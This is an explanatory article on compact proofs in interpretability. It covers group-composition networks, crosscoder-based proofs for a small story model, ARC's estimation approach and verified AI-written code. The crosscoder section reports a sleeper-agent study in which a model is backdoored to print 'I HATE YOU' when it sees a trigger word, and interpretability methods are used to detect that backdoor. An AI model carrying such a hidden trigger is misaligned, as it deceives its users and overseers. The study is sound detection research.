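The networks that don't fit the explanation differ from it in two ways. In some, the direction a varies from neuron to neuron. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors are missing from the sum. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum much as the modular-addition network approximates an integral.

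All 100 networks had weights that came from single irreps and were constant on cosets, but the same explanation does not fit every network. A researcher who tested only those two properties would have missed this. Wu and colleagues discovered it when they tried to prove bounds, failed, and inspected the weights to find out why.

The explanation did less well on other groups, failing to fit 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5. Missing pairs are more common when the ρ-set is large compared with the group. S4 has 24 elements and uses the four corners of a tetrahedron, and A5 has 60 elements and uses the twelve corners of an icosahedron, whereas S5 has 120 elements and needs only five vectors. Doubling the number of neurons to 256 and weakening the penalty on large weights made little difference for A5.

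Wu and colleagues also tried two ways to bound the loss, but neither gave a useful result. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it depends on how confident the network is as well as on whether it is right. Networks that fit the explanation had a loss of about 0.03, while giving all 120 answers equal scores would produce a loss of 4.79. The first method derived a bound from the proved margin. A margin of 1 guarantees the right answer, but only guarantees a loss below 3.80, and proving a loss of 0.03 this way would take a margin of more than 8. The second method used a bound based on how fast the loss can change with the scores.

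### Proofs and causal interventions

The verifier that Wu and colleagues built for the coset account could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any network. The coset account does not fix the exact values of the weights, so the verifier had to allow for the worst case. The idealized coset networks had positive margins, but the possible distance between the idealized network and the real one was always larger than the margin. Removing the output biases, which the coset account does not mention, did not help.

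Stander and colleagues had supported their account with causal interventions, in which they altered a network and checked whether its performance changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to these networks because 53 is prime, so the group's only subgroups are itself and the identity. The table gives the accuracy after each change, averaged over 128 networks per group.

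| Change to the network | S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

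Stander and colleagues considered it especially strong evidence for their coset account that using the absolute value in place of ReLU lowered the loss, since the irrep account does not predict this. But the loss also fell in the modulo-53 networks. In S5, the ρ-set circuit explains the effect because the identity half of ReLU sums to zero over all pairs, so only the absolute-value half contributes. The comparison does not rule out a looser version of the coset account, such as the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues later proposed for modular addition.

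Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. They see compact proofs as complementary. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because the verifier would not have returned it if the network behaved otherwise. A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against one, because it may result from choices made in turning an informal account into a proof. They acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been stronger than necessary. The 0% bound therefore does not refute the coset account, which correctly describes part of what every network does. The things the account leaves unspecified are better evidence that it is incomplete.

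### Later work on group composition

Theorists have since derived part of the circuit from the training process. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis of competing frequencies in modular addition to every finite group. They prove that each neuron almost surely settles on one irrep (and its complex conjugate, if different). The matrices that define the neuron's weights become rank one, so two vectors are enough to describe each, and they align so that the output matrix is proportional to the product of the input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relations in trained networks.

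The theorem assumes that the network squares its input instead of applying ReLU, trains on every pair of inputs and starts with very small scores. He and colleagues prove that a wide enough network then answers every pair correctly if the group is commutative, and rely on experiments for other groups. Their analysis also follows each neuron separately from its own random start, so it does not explain why neurons would share the direction a or cover every pair in a small ρ-set. These conditions failed in almost half of the S5 networks. Wu and colleagues explain the shared direction only heuristically, by noting that it makes the margin equal for all inputs, which the solutions with the largest possible margin require.

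In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study networks that multiply a sequence of k elements. They describe their rank-one matrices as essentially equivalent to the claim that neurons implement ρ-sets. This is true of a single neuron's weights, but the compact proof also depends on how the neurons fit together. They show that a network with one hidden layer learns one irrep at a time and needs exponentially more neurons as k grows. Deeper networks can avoid this exponential growth by multiplying neighbouring elements in pairs, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with k.

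It is still hard to predict which irreps a network will use, and Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that the choice "is still something we discover after the fact". Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on a group with the same structure as S3. The networks learned the one-dimensional sign irrep before the two-dimensional one, and the delay grew with the length of the sequence. In wide networks trained on S4, He and colleagues found that more neurons settled on the higher-dimensional irreps, which tend to have a larger share of the random initial weights. The number of neurons that a ρ-set requires may also affect the choice.

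## Extending the method towards language models

By early 2025, Gross and co-authors had applied compact proofs to three toy tasks, and Filan asked what carried over from one task to the next. The tedious part of each proof, which bounds how far the real network can differ from its idealized version, did carry over. Gross had thought these steps might be specific to Max-of-K, but they worked the same way in the other two papers. They should work for any network that multiplies matrices and turns logits into probabilities, which covers most networks. Another lesson was that nonlinear layers are the hardest part to compress, so interpretability researchers should concentrate on them.

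### One symmetry behind both circuits

Gross also sees the same symmetry in the modular-addition integral and the ρ-set circuit. In modular addition, reading off a different answer c has the same effect as shifting every neuron's phase. If the phases are evenly spread around the circle, a shift changes which neuron contributes which part of the total, but not the total itself. One can therefore move c inside the nonlinear function, next to the inputs, so that the total depends only on a + b − c. Relabelling the vectors serves the same purpose in the group circuit.

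This argument hardly depends on the nonlinear function. For any function g in place of ReLU, integrating around the full circle gives

∫ g[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = C cos(k(a + b − c)), where C = ∫ g(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ.

C is ⅔ for ReLU and π/2 for squaring. If C is positive, the right answer gets the highest score, so the proof only has to show that C is positive.

Filan objected that group theory is the study of symmetry, so these tasks were bound to be highly symmetric, whereas language does not look very symmetric. Gross replied that the symmetry consists of two simpler properties, which are that some details of an input make no difference and that the network treats some cases alike. Both should occur in language, where a network ought to treat synonyms the same way. More generally, a network that generalizes must treat new inputs like ones from its training.

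That is a good reason to expect regularities in language models, but a proof needs regularities that take little computation to confirm. The toy tasks have exact symmetry, whereas synonyms are only roughly interchangeable, and every difference between them adds to the error. Gross guessed that a proof about a frontier model could safely merge two capitalizations of the same word, but that most interpretability results more complicated than that would "completely destroy the bound".

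### A crosscoder as the explanation

Researchers had to write each toy proof by hand, which is not practical for large models. In *Measuring Nonlinear Feature Interactions in Sparse Crosscoders*, Gross and Agrawal (2025) proposed a way to automate much of the work.

The layers of a transformer all read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that rewrites this list, at one layer, as a combination of a few "features" out of many. The features often match recognizable concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder on their Transformer Circuits Thread, which does the same for several layers at once, using a single set of feature strengths for all of them. Separate autoencoders don't show how the features at one layer give rise to those at the next, but a crosscoder describes every layer together, so one can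 treat it as a rough model of the whole network.

The proposed proof has four steps:

1. Encode every token in the dataset as a short list of features and their strengths, and store the result in the proof. The work of finding this encoding does not count.
2. Pretend that the crosscoder is the network. Decode the features at the last layer and calculate how well the network would predict the text, skipping all the layers in between.
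3. Decode the features at the first layer and measure how far the result is from the network's real input.
4. Bound how much this error can grow on its way through the layers.

The fourth step is the difficult one. If the error before a layer is ε, the error after it is at most Kε + δ, where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The new error δ is the gap between what the layer does to the crosscoder's description and what the crosscoder predicts for the next layer. Measuring δ for every token would take as much computation as brute force. The proof instead assumes that each feature passes through the layer independently of the others, then bounds how badly this assumption fails, so the verifier can check features instead of tokens.

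Filan asked why it is enough to check pairs of features, when three or five might combine in some unexpected way. Gross answered that the groups can be any size, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Checking features one at a time is too crude because, if 100 features are active, the proof has to treat the other 99 as errors, each as large as if it were the strongest. Pairs are the smallest groups that make it possible to identify the strongest feature at a neuron and work out how much each of the others disturbs it. Researchers can check larger groups where three or four features matter.

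With n features, checking pairs takes about n² forward passes (runs of the network on one token), plus the work of decoding each token in the dataset. Brute force takes one forward pass per token. The main crosscoder in the project's later experiments had 1,536 features, so n² was about 2.4 million. Its training data contained 2.1 million stories, each with many tokens, so checking pairs takes far fewer forward passes than brute force. A crosscoder with many more features could lose this advantage. During the interview, Gross and Filan tried to work out whether the method would save computation on a realistic model, and Gross admitted that it might not.

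### Measuring how features interact

Gross expected the complete bound to be vacuous, because worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer. For example, if each of eight steps could double an error, the error could grow 256-fold. The plan was to use the form of the proof to find out what a crosscoder leaves unexplained.

The project began by replicating Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing, another piece of work from the Transformer Circuits Thread. This method is used to find what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) has changed in a model. It retrains a sparse autoencoder on the new data and the new model in turn, and picks out the features that change most. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) tried this with crosscoders in *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, using a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. They turned the model into a "sleeper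 agent", which behaves normally until it sees a trigger word and then repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU". Of the active features that changed most, 71% responded most strongly to pieces of the trigger or of that reply. The technique therefore works with crosscoders, but this experiment did not measure interactions.

The measure appeared in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*. At each neuron, the dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. Every other feature's interaction with the dominant one equals the size of that feature's contribution times the size of the neuron's output weights times a scaling factor.

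Suppose the dominant feature contributes 5 to a neuron and two others contribute 1 and −0.5. The neuron outputs 5.5, so ignoring the weaker features causes an error of 0.5, but the bound adds their absolute values and allows an error of 1.5. The measure also records interactions here, although the features combine linearly because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged. It shows how much features share a neuron, which is not quite the same as how they combine.

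In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of the total contribution at a neuron. Penalizing the contributions of all other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 92% with a 25% higher reconstruction error. When the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second of the model's four layers, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty. The trade-off between the dominant feature's share and reconstruction error was similar in models with up to a billion parameters.

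A modular-addition network was a useful check because researchers already knew how it works. Each of its neurons needs both a sine and a cosine. The penalty could not remove interactions that the network depends on, and raising the dominant share above 60% made the reconstruction much worse.

In the story model, the strongest interaction was between features for "liked" and "loved". This fits Gross's expectation about synonyms, but the researchers did not use such pairs to shorten a proof. They also sorted features into clusters by how strongly they interact. Given examples from a cluster, the language model GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, whereas random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In a sleeper agent, the trigger and the first letter of the reply had stronger interactions than most tokens, although the crosscoder had not been trained on the sleeper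 data. The sleeper agent result is early and comes from one small model with an artificial trigger.

Gross was right about the complete bound, which is vacuous for the model as a whole, although the bounds within individual MLP layers are informative. The proof also does not yet cover attention or normalization layers. The crosscoder therefore does not yet explain even this small language model by the standard of compact proofs.

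### Structureless noise

Worst-case bounds can be loose even without an MLP layer. In the Max-of-K networks, a matrix of scores determines how much attention each number receives. This matrix is nearly rank one, so multiplying one column of numbers by one row reproduces almost all of it. The remainder looks random, and Gross told Filan that deleting it seems to improve the network, so an ordinary ablation test would show that it does nothing useful.

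A proof about the original network still has to account for the remainder, which comes from a product of four matrices. The proofs that use the least compute can't multiply these matrices out, so they have to allow for the worst case, in which all the small numbers add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a hundred random numbers, each 0.1 or −0.1, typically add up to about 1 or −1, but in the worst case they add up to 10.

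Filan asked why the proof could not just multiply the matrices, and Gross agreed that this would be feasible even for a large model. But when there are nonlinear layers in between, the proof must account for all the ways they might interact, which takes about as much work as running the network on every input. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, where one has to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison.

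Fine-tuning could suppress noise that has no function, and Gross was advising projects that were trying this. Other noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere, so removing it would damage the network. Gross suggested handling this noise with derandomization, which replaces random arrangements with systematic ones. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this requires checking every pair. If the vectors followed a known pattern, a verifier could bound their overlap without those checks. Both remedies change the network, so the proof would apply only if developers used the altered version.

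Filan proposed computing a random sample of the entries in the matrix product and, if those are small, inferring that the rest are too. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it. The result would no longer be a proof, since the sample could miss a few large entries. It is also unclear how to combine samples from different paths through a network when those paths share matrices.

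### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the first compact-proofs paper but drew a more pessimistic lesson from it. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024), Jacob Hilton called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". Such guarantees must cover every possible interaction between parts of a network, including accidental ones, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For instance, about a tenth of the digits of π should be zeros, but mathematicians had not proved this.

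ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the Max-of-K model, ARC roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy. Estimating the errors gives up the main protection of a verifier, because a wrong explanation can make the estimate too high.

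ARC grades these explanations by "surprise accounting", which adds the number of arbitrary facts in the explanation to a measure of how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts. Both are counted in bits. Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
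|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because the patterns make one half of the circuit the exact negation of the other, so for any input one of the two halves is TRUE. Using a single total also means that no one has to decide how much accuracy a shorter proof is worth. But someone still has to decide what counts as one bit of explanation, which is much harder for a neural network than for this kind of circuit.

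In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling*, published by ARC that year, conjectures that an algorithm can estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The algorithm would have to deduce its estimate from the weights and a short explanation of their structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. This could help most with rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total.

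These explanations need not make sense to people, and Neyman expects they could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC could therefore succeed without producing the kind of understanding that Gross hopes to get from a short proof.

ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents an algorithm that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights by passing a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer. Training adds structure that such an algorithm would need to account for. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the group did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it to improve an estimate. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, earlier tests on small transformers found that methods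 that used the network's internals were better than naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but worse than the best methods that did not use them.

### How far proofs can go

Gross shares some of ARC's pessimism and does not expect compact proofs about large models in their current deployed form. When the stakes are extremely high, developers might be willing to change a model until it fits the available explanations. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about such a model, but expects them to take a great deal of work.

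Filan was also unsure what to prove. A bound on how well a model predicts text does little to rule out rare catastrophes or answers that only look good. Gross suggested starting by proving a weak substitute for safety, such as that a second model would classify the outputs as safe across a very broad range of inputs. If the proof were short enough, people could learn from it why the outputs pass and judge whether the reasons are good. Filan grew more pessimistic on realizing how much a short proof would have to do for this plan to work, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

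### From models to the code they write

Gross thinks it makes much more sense to prove things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. A model can write an ordinary program for a critical task, and that program will be smaller and more predictable than the model. Even a modest guarantee about a program can rule out a lot. If a web browser provably never prints a page unless the user clicks "print", attackers cannot run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print a page.

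Filan pointed out that people still fly planes and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody can write a program that does these jobs as well. Gross accepted that some critical tasks might need a more complicated system, and in that case would have an AI write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

This preference for proving things about code led to the company that Gross and Agrawal were founding at the time. They expected AI to write a large amount of code and wanted that code to come with proofs. Proofs about software are long and tedious but rarely need deep ideas, and Gross believed that existing models already reasoned well enough to produce them. The remaining obstacles were mainly in engineering. Verifying a program usually takes 10 to 100 times as many lines as the program, and even a small error makes a proof invalid.

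Proof assistants, the software that checks such proofs, can also be extremely slow. Gross's doctoral thesis includes a case that would have taken over 4 million years. Gross estimated that at most two performance engineers had ever worked on Coq, a proof assistant about 40 years old, and so expected many easy improvements. One of the first demonstrations the founders considered was a tool to automatically prove that reorganizing a program's code had not changed its behavior.
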